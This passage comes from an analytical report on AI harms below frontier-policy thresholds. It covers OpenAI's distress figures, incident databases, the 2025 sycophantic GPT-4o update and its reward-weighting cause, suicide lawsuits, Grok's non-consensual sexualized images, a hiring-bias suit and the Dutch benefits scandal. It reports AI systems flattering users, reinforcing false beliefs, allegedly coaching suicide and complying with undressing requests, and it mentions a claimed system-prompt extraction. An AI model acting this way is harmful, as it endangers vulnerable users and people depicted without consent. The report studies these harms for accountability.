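Adding the three numbers of people together would count some users twice, because one person can show several signs.

These figures measure signs of distress and do not show that ChatGPT caused it. Someone in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. If 0.15 percent of people would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week without ChatGPT, OpenAI's figure would be no higher than expected. If the usual rate were 0.10 percent, the figure would include 400,000 more people than expected, but that might be because people in distress use ChatGPT more than others do.

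The signs are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose 500 in every million users show real signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, or about 300 people, it will flag about 700 in total, or 0.07 percent. That is the figure OpenAI reports, although the true rate in this example is 0.05 percent. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and it warns that later figures may not be comparable with these.

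The last two columns of the table compare an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version. On the hard tests for psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27 percent to 92 percent. OpenAI made this change in about two months by training the model to behave differently. The two versions would probably have scored about the same on a test for dangerous capabilities.

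For two of the three signs, the update looked better on the hard tests than in real use. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to go wrong, so the tests are not meant to predict everyday rates. The standard is also partly a matter of judgment, since the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI's post leaves out how often ChatGPT still gives an undesired reply in real use. A 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. Without that number, outsiders can estimate how many distressed people use ChatGPT but not how many of them get an undesired reply.

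### What incident databases count

News reports cover some harms that chatbot companies cannot see in their logs, such as scams that use cloned voices. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, groups all reports about one event into a single entry. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Atherton is one of the database's editors.

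| Theme | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
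| Government power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Most of these harms do not require a model near a capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. Older systems can easily clone a voice or invent a legal citation.

But the table is a poor guide to which harms are most common. Of the 25 political incidents, 14 are from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around its election and searched the local press for earlier ones. Without that search, the political group would have had 11 incidents, the same as the chatbot group. Another country may have had as many fake videos that no editor searched for.

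Each entry also counts as one incident regardless of how many people it affected. In one entry, scammers tricked a Florida couple with an AI-generated image of their missing puppy. In another, automated moderation on the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. A more recent entry in the AI Incident Database covers a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to take about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. That is an average of at most about $1,400 per person, and the total is less than 3 percent of the financial threshold in California's law.

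The number of reports depends heavily on whether victims know what happened. People who lose money to a celebrity deepfake usually find out. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool may never know the employer used one. If newspapers covered 1 in 20 deepfake scams but only 1 in 10,000 unfair rejections, 27 entries about scams would represent 540 scams, while 5 entries about hiring would represent 50,000 rejections.

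According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of criminals and other malicious users rose eightfold from 2022. Discrimination reports may have fallen because AI systems became fairer, or because journalists moved on to deepfakes. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, often because a scam's victims could see which website it appeared on but not which tool had made it. It is hard to apply a developer's own safety policy to those cases.

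Official reports will not fill most of these gaps because, as Booth notes, European and Californian law requires developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts AI incidents by automatically collecting news reports in several languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. By November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Hazards are things that could plausibly cause harm later, and they include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise in their number reflects more coverage of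 AI.

The wider search finds small harms that an editor might skip. In one entry, an employee of South Korea's procurement service uploaded photos of 189 committee members to ChatGPT while testing an AI system. The privacy breach would have been the same with a much weaker model.

People also disagree about how severe an incident was. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was very small, and some of the reports were incomplete. Still, if experts disagree about the severity of harm that has already happened, a developer will have trouble predicting whether a new model's harms would count as severe.

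### Slow changes across a population

Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could not detect cumulative harm, such as a user becoming more dependent over months. They did find harm building up within conversations. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, users kept adding new beliefs and Claude endorsed those too. The hypothetical user whom Li and colleagues describe shows the same pattern. The potential for distorted value judgments and actions more often stayed at the same level throughout a conversation.

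OpenAI is working on recognizing risks that only become clear over time, because warning signs may be spread across many messages that look harmless individually. This work has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others, so it would not cover an increasingly lonely user who never mentions either.

People's writing and ideas may also become more alike when many people use the same few models. In the Claude conversations, users asked for complete love messages and job applications and often appeared to use them unchanged, which suggests how this could happen. But a chatbot's logs contain only what people wrote with its help, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a whole population's writing has converged.

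A researcher could compare 10,000 cover letters from 2021 with 10,000 from 2026 and measure how many phrases the letters in each set share. If the newer letters were more alike, AI would be only one possible cause. Employers might have started asking the same questions, or more applicants might have copied the same template from a careers website. Comparing chatbot users with non-users could also understate AI's effect, because non-users may pick up phrases from letters that chatbots wrote.

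An unexpected outage would make a better test, because it would take the chatbot away from everyone at once. If letters became more varied during a week without it, the chatbot had probably been making them more alike. But a week is too short to show whether people who had used it for five years had stopped developing their own style.

Losing a skill is difficult to study for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues count the loss as disempowering only if people need the skill to understand the world or act on their values. By their definition, sailors who have GPS are not disempowered when they can no longer navigate by the stars. Staff at a benefits office who could no longer assess claims by hand might meet the definition. But no single conversation would reveal this, and the office might discover it only when the software failed.

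### Where usage data and experiments disagree

Both experiments and usage data show that people tend to like sycophantic chatbots. Ratings of Claude conversations are consistent with the preference that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Experimental results and usage data differ more on how chatbots distort people's beliefs.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and the most persuasive ones made many false claims. In the Claude conversations, agreement was a much more common source of distortion than invented facts. Users brought a belief, asked Claude to confirm it, and then built on the answer. Everyday harm may therefore come less from chatbots changing people's minds than from making people surer of what they already think. But some of the difference may be due to the method, because extravagant agreement is easier for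 an AI model to detect in a transcript than a plausible false statistic.

The Claude study also contrasts sharply with the one by Velez and colleagues, who found that eight weeks of secret persuasion had almost no effect on voters' views of basic income. That experiment measured an average, which can be close to zero even if a few people are badly affected. Severe reality distortion potential appears in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, so an experiment in which 1,000 people each had one conversation would probably include one case or none. The topics differ too, and few people have as much at stake in a chat about basic income as in one about whether to leave their partner.

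Experiments are clearly better at identifying causes. Cheng and colleagues showed that a sycophantic chatbot makes people feel more in the right than a disapproving one does. The Claude data cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the user's existing beliefs, because people who already think someone is stalking them are more likely to ask the chatbot about it.

A company could combine the two methods by giving a random half of its users a less sycophantic version and comparing the rates of severe cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall by half, from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 2,600, it would need about 62,000 conversations in each group if they were independent. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has enough for both groups in about two minutes. The company would need more than this because some conversations would come from the same users, and it would need to run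 the test for months to detect slow effects. Outside researchers could not run the test without the company's help.

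## Four documented cases of harm below the thresholds

Lawsuits and official inquiries can reveal details that usage figures omit, such as which test a company did not run. A single case can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes which safeguard failed, but not how often the harm happens. It rarely establishes the cause until a court or an inquiry has tested the evidence. Of the four cases below, only the Dutch benefits scandal has gone through a parliamentary inquiry. The GPT-4o case rests partly on OpenAI's admissions and partly on lawsuits that accuse the company of much more. The images in the Grok case were public, and nearly everything in the Workday case is still an allegation.

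### GPT-4o's ratings in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. In August, its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model in the four areas that the company's frontier safety policy then covered. The model was rated "low" for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and acting autonomously, and just above the threshold for "medium" for persuasion. None of these ratings was high enough to block a release. A commentary also titled *GPT-4o System Card* complained that "medium" thresholds "don't matter at all".

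The low ratings look right. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of hacking puzzles written for high school students and 1 percent of those written for professionals. It failed all 100 trials testing whether it could copy itself and gather resources.

OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots from GPT-4o were more persuasive on political topics than articles by professional writers. The AI versions were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI also tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people. A conversation with it moved opinions 65 percent as far as a conversation with a person did, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later.

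These tests measured how well GPT-4o could move people towards a position that someone else had chosen. A sycophantic model instead agrees with what the user already thinks. A model could be bad at political persuasion and still tell a frightened man that his neighbors really are spying on him, so a stricter persuasion threshold probably would not have prevented the problems that followed in 2025.

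OpenAI did notice an early sign of a related problem when some testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." These cases appeared benign to OpenAI, which promised to study how such attachments might develop over longer periods. The cases did not factor into any of the four ratings.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company realized by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which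 took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days was enough to affect many conversations.

OpenAI traces the problem to how it trained the update. In this training, a model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the ones that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

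An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to quit a secure job to sell homemade candles. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, even though the model's ability to write either reply is the same.

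The system prompt may explain some or all of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could account for the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency fix, so the differences do not show that the original prompt caused it.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

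- Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such.
- The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about harm done by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of ordinary users, people seemed to like the new version.

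OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model, but users in a trial liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because people tend to enjoy flattery, and adding more users would only have measured that enjoyment more precisely.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test to enforce that rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the update clearly went against the Spec. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was still not part of the release process more than eight months after the subject appeared in the system card. These gaps seriously weaken the argument that a frontier safety policy can leave out a harm because another of the company's documents covers it.

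OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

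The promise to block launches works like a threshold based on propensity. However, OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model should have failed. The post-mortem is the company's own account, though its admissions are fairly credible because they could be used against it in court.

### The suits over deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known suit against OpenAI, the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), on August 26, 2025, after the death of their son Adam. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they write that Adam began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024, and they allege that it went on to coach him in planning his suicide. Adam died on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed. If the Raines are right, the ordinary version of GPT-4o,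 which OpenAI later restored, was dangerous too.

The family's seven claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, such as by making emergency services easier to reach.

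In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported another suit, over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The plaintiffs say that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a mentally unstable man, began using ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after OpenAI had released GPT-4o. Seven other suits then pending claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including people with no history of mental illness. Soelberg's estate has a separate case in federal court. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case in April 2026.

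Most of the state cases are now together in San Francisco, where the Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve of them on February 3. The plaintiffs who requested coordination blame several features of ChatGPT's design: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. The judge found that the cases were complex and belonged together, but did not rule on whether any of these features had harmed anyone.

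By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the families argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect.

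Not all of the newer suits are about GPT-4o. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT gave his 15-year-old son Mathias dark philosophical ideas and romanticized death before Mathias killed himself in April 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so Mathias was presumably talking to a newer model in his last weeks. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that Habib believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

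Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The states may have an easier task than the families, because proving that a safety claim was misleading generally doesn't require proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

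The families have to show that a chatbot can contribute to a suicide and that ChatGPT did in their case. The experiments on sycophancy help a little with the first point, since they show that flattering replies change how people judge their own conduct, but they measured nothing close to suicide. The transcripts help with the second because they record what ChatGPT wrote, but they do not show what the person would have done without it. OpenAI's figures on distress among its users do not settle either point, because they do not show what caused the distress.

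### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's post, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok often posted the altered picture publicly under her post.

Two estimates of the scale appeared in January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times, counting more conservatively, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok made over nine days were sexualized images of women.

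The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A larger uncertainty is how many of the 3 million images altered a photo of a real person without consent. The group did not examine the users' requests, and its total could include invented people and adults who had asked for pictures of themselves. Even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, there would be 300,000 such images from those 11 days.

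None of this required an advanced model, and "nudify" apps had done it for years. X made it much easier by adding a free tool to a social network that had the photographs and people who knew the victims. Testing the image model alone would not have shown that the pictures would appear under the victims' own posts.

xAI did have a frontier safety policy. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 covered malicious use, by which it mainly meant weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Interestingly, it relied partly on propensity. One condition for release was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests. xAI could have set a similar limit on requests to undress real people, so the policy failed here because of the subjects it covered and not because of how it measured them. The limit would also have to be far stricter. If users made 3 million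 such requests, a model that complied with 1 in 20 would still produce 150,000 images.

xAI changed the product in stages. On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app. Critics pointed out that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. Several days later, X announced that it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters reporters found that the chatbot still complied with most of their test requests, including some where they had told it that the person did not consent.

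Regulators acted much faster than they usually do:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within two weeks of the first wave of reports.
- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.
- California's attorney general ordered xAI on January 16 to stop producing and distributing the images.
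- The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26 over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features.
- Data protection authorities in the UK and Ireland opened their own investigations in February.

The regulators could act on the images and on how X ran its service without knowing whether Grok had crossed a capability threshold. Opening an investigation does not mean they found that anyone broke the law.

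Musk held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal material with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He also said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That statement does not contradict the campaign group's estimate, which also counted images of children in underwear or sexual poses. X could have stopped nearly all of the images with one change to the product, while the police would have had to find thousands of users in dozens of countries. Users still share the blame, because they asked Grok for the pictures.

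### Mobley v. Workday

Many large employers use software from the American company Workday to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 on and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

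An unbroken run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. If each application has a 97 percent chance of rejection, independent of the others, about 1 in 20 people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time. Mobley would need to show that the software passes over older, Black or disabled applicants more often than similar applicants outside those groups. Only Workday and its customers have the records needed to calculate that. A lawsuit can force them to hand over those records, and is one of the few ways an outsider can learn whether such a tool is fair.

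Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers set the criteria and make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the screening to it. Under the ruling, a software maker can face a discrimination claim over decisions that its customers nominally make.

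In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 and over from across the country to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. At this step, applicants must show that they are in a similar position to one another, which is much easier than showing that the software harmed them. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

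The frontier safety policies do not cover this case. Workday is not one of the twelve companies that METR counted as having one, and Mobley's first applications predate the current generation of chatbots. If he proves his case, the safeguard that failed will probably be testing on real applicants, which Workday or its customers either did inadequately or did not do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

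The worst harm of the four involved the simplest system. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help check claims for childcare benefits. The model scored each application from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain errors or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

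False alarms from the model often did serious harm because of how officials responded, when they should have led only to some paperwork. Officials stopped payments while they investigated, and they applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cancel the whole benefit. A parent who could not document a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay the full year's benefit, perhaps €15,000. Officials could also label parents grossly negligent with little justification, which stopped them from getting a manageable repayment plan. This affected tens of thousands of parents. Many lost their savings, and some lost their jobs or homes.

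In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, and later fined it €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for passing the harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the strict reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since paid most of the recognized victims at least €30,000 each, and the total runs to billions of euros.

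It is harder to say how much of the harm came from the model. Officials chose some groups of families for investigation without using it. In one case, they stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. The strict rules would still have ruined some families without the model. If the tax authority had used the model under milder rules, it would still have discriminated, but most of the families it wrongly flagged could have cleared up the matter in weeks.

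Even after an inquiry, it can be hard to tell which harms the scandal caused, as with the children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that authorities had placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, and many people concluded that the scandal was the cause. In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and did not find that the affected ones were more likely to face child protection measures. That result is an average, so it doesn't rule out that debt and stress led to particular parents losing their children.

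No frontier safety policy existed at the time, and none of today's would have flagged the model, which could only rank applications. The total cost is well over the one billion dollars in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it built up through thousands of separate decisions over several years. Ordinary safeguards might have worked: a ban on using nationality, a reason for every score, repayments in proportion to the mistake, and judges willing to question the tax authority. The highest administrative court did not abandon its strict reading of the law until October 2019, after officials had been demanding the repayments for years.

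## What trustworthy-AI frameworks cover

The Dutch tax authority's risk model used applicants' nationality as a factor, and its scores came with no explanation for officials. Trustworthy-AI frameworks address both faults, and they apply to simple ranking models as well as to the newest chatbots. The main frameworks began to appear in 2019, six years after the tax authority started using the model. Together they mention nearly all the harms that frontier safety policies leave out, but only one discusses in much detail how to measure those harms, and none requires developers to act on a bad result.

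### The three main lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group presented in April 2019, describes a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements. According to a summary in the online library Altiorem, also titled *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the first is "human agency and oversight", meaning that people stay in control of decisions. The others concern technical safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* says that a system should meet these requirements "to be deemed trustworthy", and that an assessment list helps people check each one. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that this list is mainly for developers and for the organizations that deploy their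 systems.

Governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability. In May 2024 the OECD revised the text to cover misinformation, misuse, and ways to override or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

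The third list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "privacy enhanced" and "fair with their harmful biases managed". It also describes four kinds of work for an organization: setting rules and responsibilities, working out the context and its risks, measuring those risks, and managing them.

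NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document usually called the generative AI profile, applies this to generative AI. It describes 12 risks and then gives long tables of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it is meant to address. It is by far the most detailed of these texts.

The profile and the frontier safety policies use nearly opposite criteria to select risks. OpenAI's criteria cover dangers that a company must prepare for before they first occur. NIST limited the profile to risks already supported by evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. That rule favors bias and privacy, which researchers had studied for years, although weapons still come first on NIST's list.

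### Five kinds of harm, three tests

The table below applies three tests to the lists. The EU entries use the names of the seven requirements. The EU assessment list covers all seven, so the measures column shows only what the other two texts add.

| Kind of harm | Is it named? | Is there a measure? | Does a bad result require anyone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes, in all three | NIST: several fairness metrics | No. NIST suggests ways to reduce it |
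| Privacy violations | Yes, in all three | NIST: simulated attacks, with no pass mark | No. NIST suggests dealing with leaks and obeying reporting laws |
| Harmful manipulation | Mostly indirectly, through human agency, disinformation or over-reliance | Very little: NIST suggests recording a system's humanlike features | No. NIST suggests a plan to halt systems that pose unacceptable risks, including to information integrity |
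| Cumulative harm | As a broad aim (EU, OECD) or as "homogenization" and long-term risk (NIST) | Hardly: NIST concedes that such risks are difficult to estimate | No |
| Deployment-context harm | Yes, mostly as advice to consider the context | NIST: tests in realistic settings | No. The OECD wants people to be able to override or retire a system |

The last column is "no" throughout because none of these frameworks creates binding duties, which come from separate laws. The EU group wrote that systems "should" meet its requirements. OECD recommendations are "not legally binding", although the OECD expects the governments that sign up to do their best to follow them. NIST's framework is "voluntary" and its actions are "suggested".

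The OECD comes closest to a rule about stopping AI systems. It asks for mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", but doesn't specify who should use these mechanisms or when. "Undesired behaviour" refers to how a system tends to behave, which capability thresholds mostly ignore. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would easily fit the clause.

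### Bias and privacy

Bias gets the fullest treatment. NIST includes "performance disparities between sub-groups or languages" in its definition, so a chatbot that gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English would count even if it never insulted anyone. NIST also suggests standard fairness metrics, three of which are easy to explain with a hiring tool:

- Demographic parity: the tool shortlists the same share of each group.
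- Equal opportunity: it shortlists the same share of each group's qualified applicants.
- Equalized odds: it shortlists the same share of each group's qualified applicants, and also the same share of each group's unqualified ones.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 400 in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified. A tool that shortlists 90 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones from both groups meets the second and third standards. But it shortlists 42 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second, so it fails the first standard. The tool could reach parity by shortlisting 30 percent of the second group's unqualified applicants, but it would then fail equalized odds.

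NIST does not choose between the metrics, and probably could not have chosen one for every use. The right choice depends partly on why fewer people in the second group count as qualified. If the employer credits years worked at firms that used to turn that group away, its definition of "qualified" is part of the problem, and only demographic parity would reveal it. NIST also suggests developing custom metrics with experts and affected communities, which is sensible but leaves most of the work to the employer.

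Whether a biased hiring tool causes harm also depends on what it is compared with. NIST notes in a footnote that a harm presumes a baseline, and that people disagree about the baseline when the harm is a gap between groups. Its own examples are cases where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without the AI system. By that standard, a biased tool that replaced an even more biased recruiter would not clearly cause harm.

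The NIST profile covers both leaks and inferences of personal information. A model may infer personal facts it was not given by "stitching together information from disparate sources", and the profile counts wrong inferences as potentially harmful too. NIST suggests having testers attack the system to see whether it reveals training data, personal information or someone's location, but does not specify what rate of disclosure would count as a failure. The part about location mentions users and people in the training data. A stranger in a user's holiday photo may be neither, although an assessor could reasonably test for that under "personal" information.

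The suggested responses to bias and privacy problems are mild. For bias, they include rebalancing data and filtering outputs. For privacy, they include addressing any exposure of personal data and reporting incidents where the law requires it. NIST tags the stronger measures for other risks. It suggests a plan to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", tagged for weapons, information security and information integrity. Minimum standards for approving a release are tagged for weapons, false statements, and dangerous or hateful content, and criteria for deactivating a system are tagged only for information security.

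The tags in NIST's profile are inconsistent, so they support only limited conclusions. Even its main privacy test is not tagged "Data Privacy". A company could also apply its halting plan to a biased system, since the wording of that action covers any unacceptable risk. But the material tagged with bias offers many ways to measure and reduce it and no advice on when to halt a system.

### Manipulation under other names

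Manipulation isn't named in the titles of the seven EU requirements, but it fits most naturally under human agency and oversight, because someone whose judgment has been bypassed is not really making the decision. The OECD also lists "autonomy of individuals" among the values to respect, and separately mentions misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI.

NIST divides the subject differently and has no entry for an assistant that manipulates its own user. Its "Information Integrity" risk covers disinformation campaigns, much like the influence operations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents. Its "Human-AI Configuration" risk covers people who rely too much on a system or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST mentions "manipulation" alongside extortion and weapons in a suggestion to check how systems handle malicious requests, but there the manipulator is the user.

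The frameworks would cover some cases because they involve false statements. The shop assistant's claim that only two coats are left is false, and NIST calls a false statement confabulation when a model makes it confidently. An assessor could check the assistant's claims against the stock records. But if only two coats really were left, the assistant could repeat this every 30 seconds to an anxious customer and still pass the check. Appeals to guilt would also pass, because they need not contain any factual claim.

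This gap matters because better measures now exist. An organization could count the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini. Such counts would fit under any of the three lists, but the organization would have to know about the method and choose to use it.

### Slow harms and particular settings

The EU and OECD texts address cumulative harm mainly by stating goals that it would undermine. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the EU guidelines say developers should consider "broader society" as a stakeholder for as long as a system exists. The OECD wants AI to augment human abilities and reduce inequality. These goals give an assessor nothing to check, because no single chatbot determines whether, for example, a web forum survives.

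NIST is more specific. It writes that risks may appear "abruptly or across extended periods", and that some arise beyond any single system or organization. One of its examples is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and all make the same mistake. It also includes homogenization, the tendency of AI outputs to become too uniform. These are the slow harms that frontier policies miss, so trustworthy-AI frameworks contain more than vague hopes about them.

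NIST offers much less on measurement. It suggests keeping special risk levels for monoculture, but an employer that tests its own hiring tool cannot see how many competitors have bought the same one. For homogenization, it suggests checking how much of a model's training data came from other models. That may keep the next model from getting worse, but it would not show whether applicants' cover letters had started to sound the same. NIST acknowledges that current gaps in measurement make it hard to estimate "ecosystem-level or longitudinal risks" precisely. It suggests that organizations record any risk they cannot quantify and explain why they cannot.

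These frameworks have the clearest advantage over frontier policies on deployment-context harm, because all three are about systems in use. NIST suggests documenting where a system will operate, who will use it and what the developer assumed, then setting up a warning for its use in a new field where those assumptions may fail. The summarizing tool that moves from sales meetings to disability claims fits this description almost exactly. NIST also suggests testing performance in real settings and recording how often staff overrule the system.

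A warning about an AI tool's errors has to reach someone who can act on it. The developer of a summarizing tool used by a benefits office knows how often the tool drops dates, and the office knows how a dropped date affects a claimant. NIST notes that some suggestions in its framework suit developers and others suit the organizations that deploy their products, and that each should work out which apply. If the office assumes the developer has tested for dropped dates and the developer assumes the office will, both can follow the framework in good faith and miss the problem.

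### Assessing a companion chatbot

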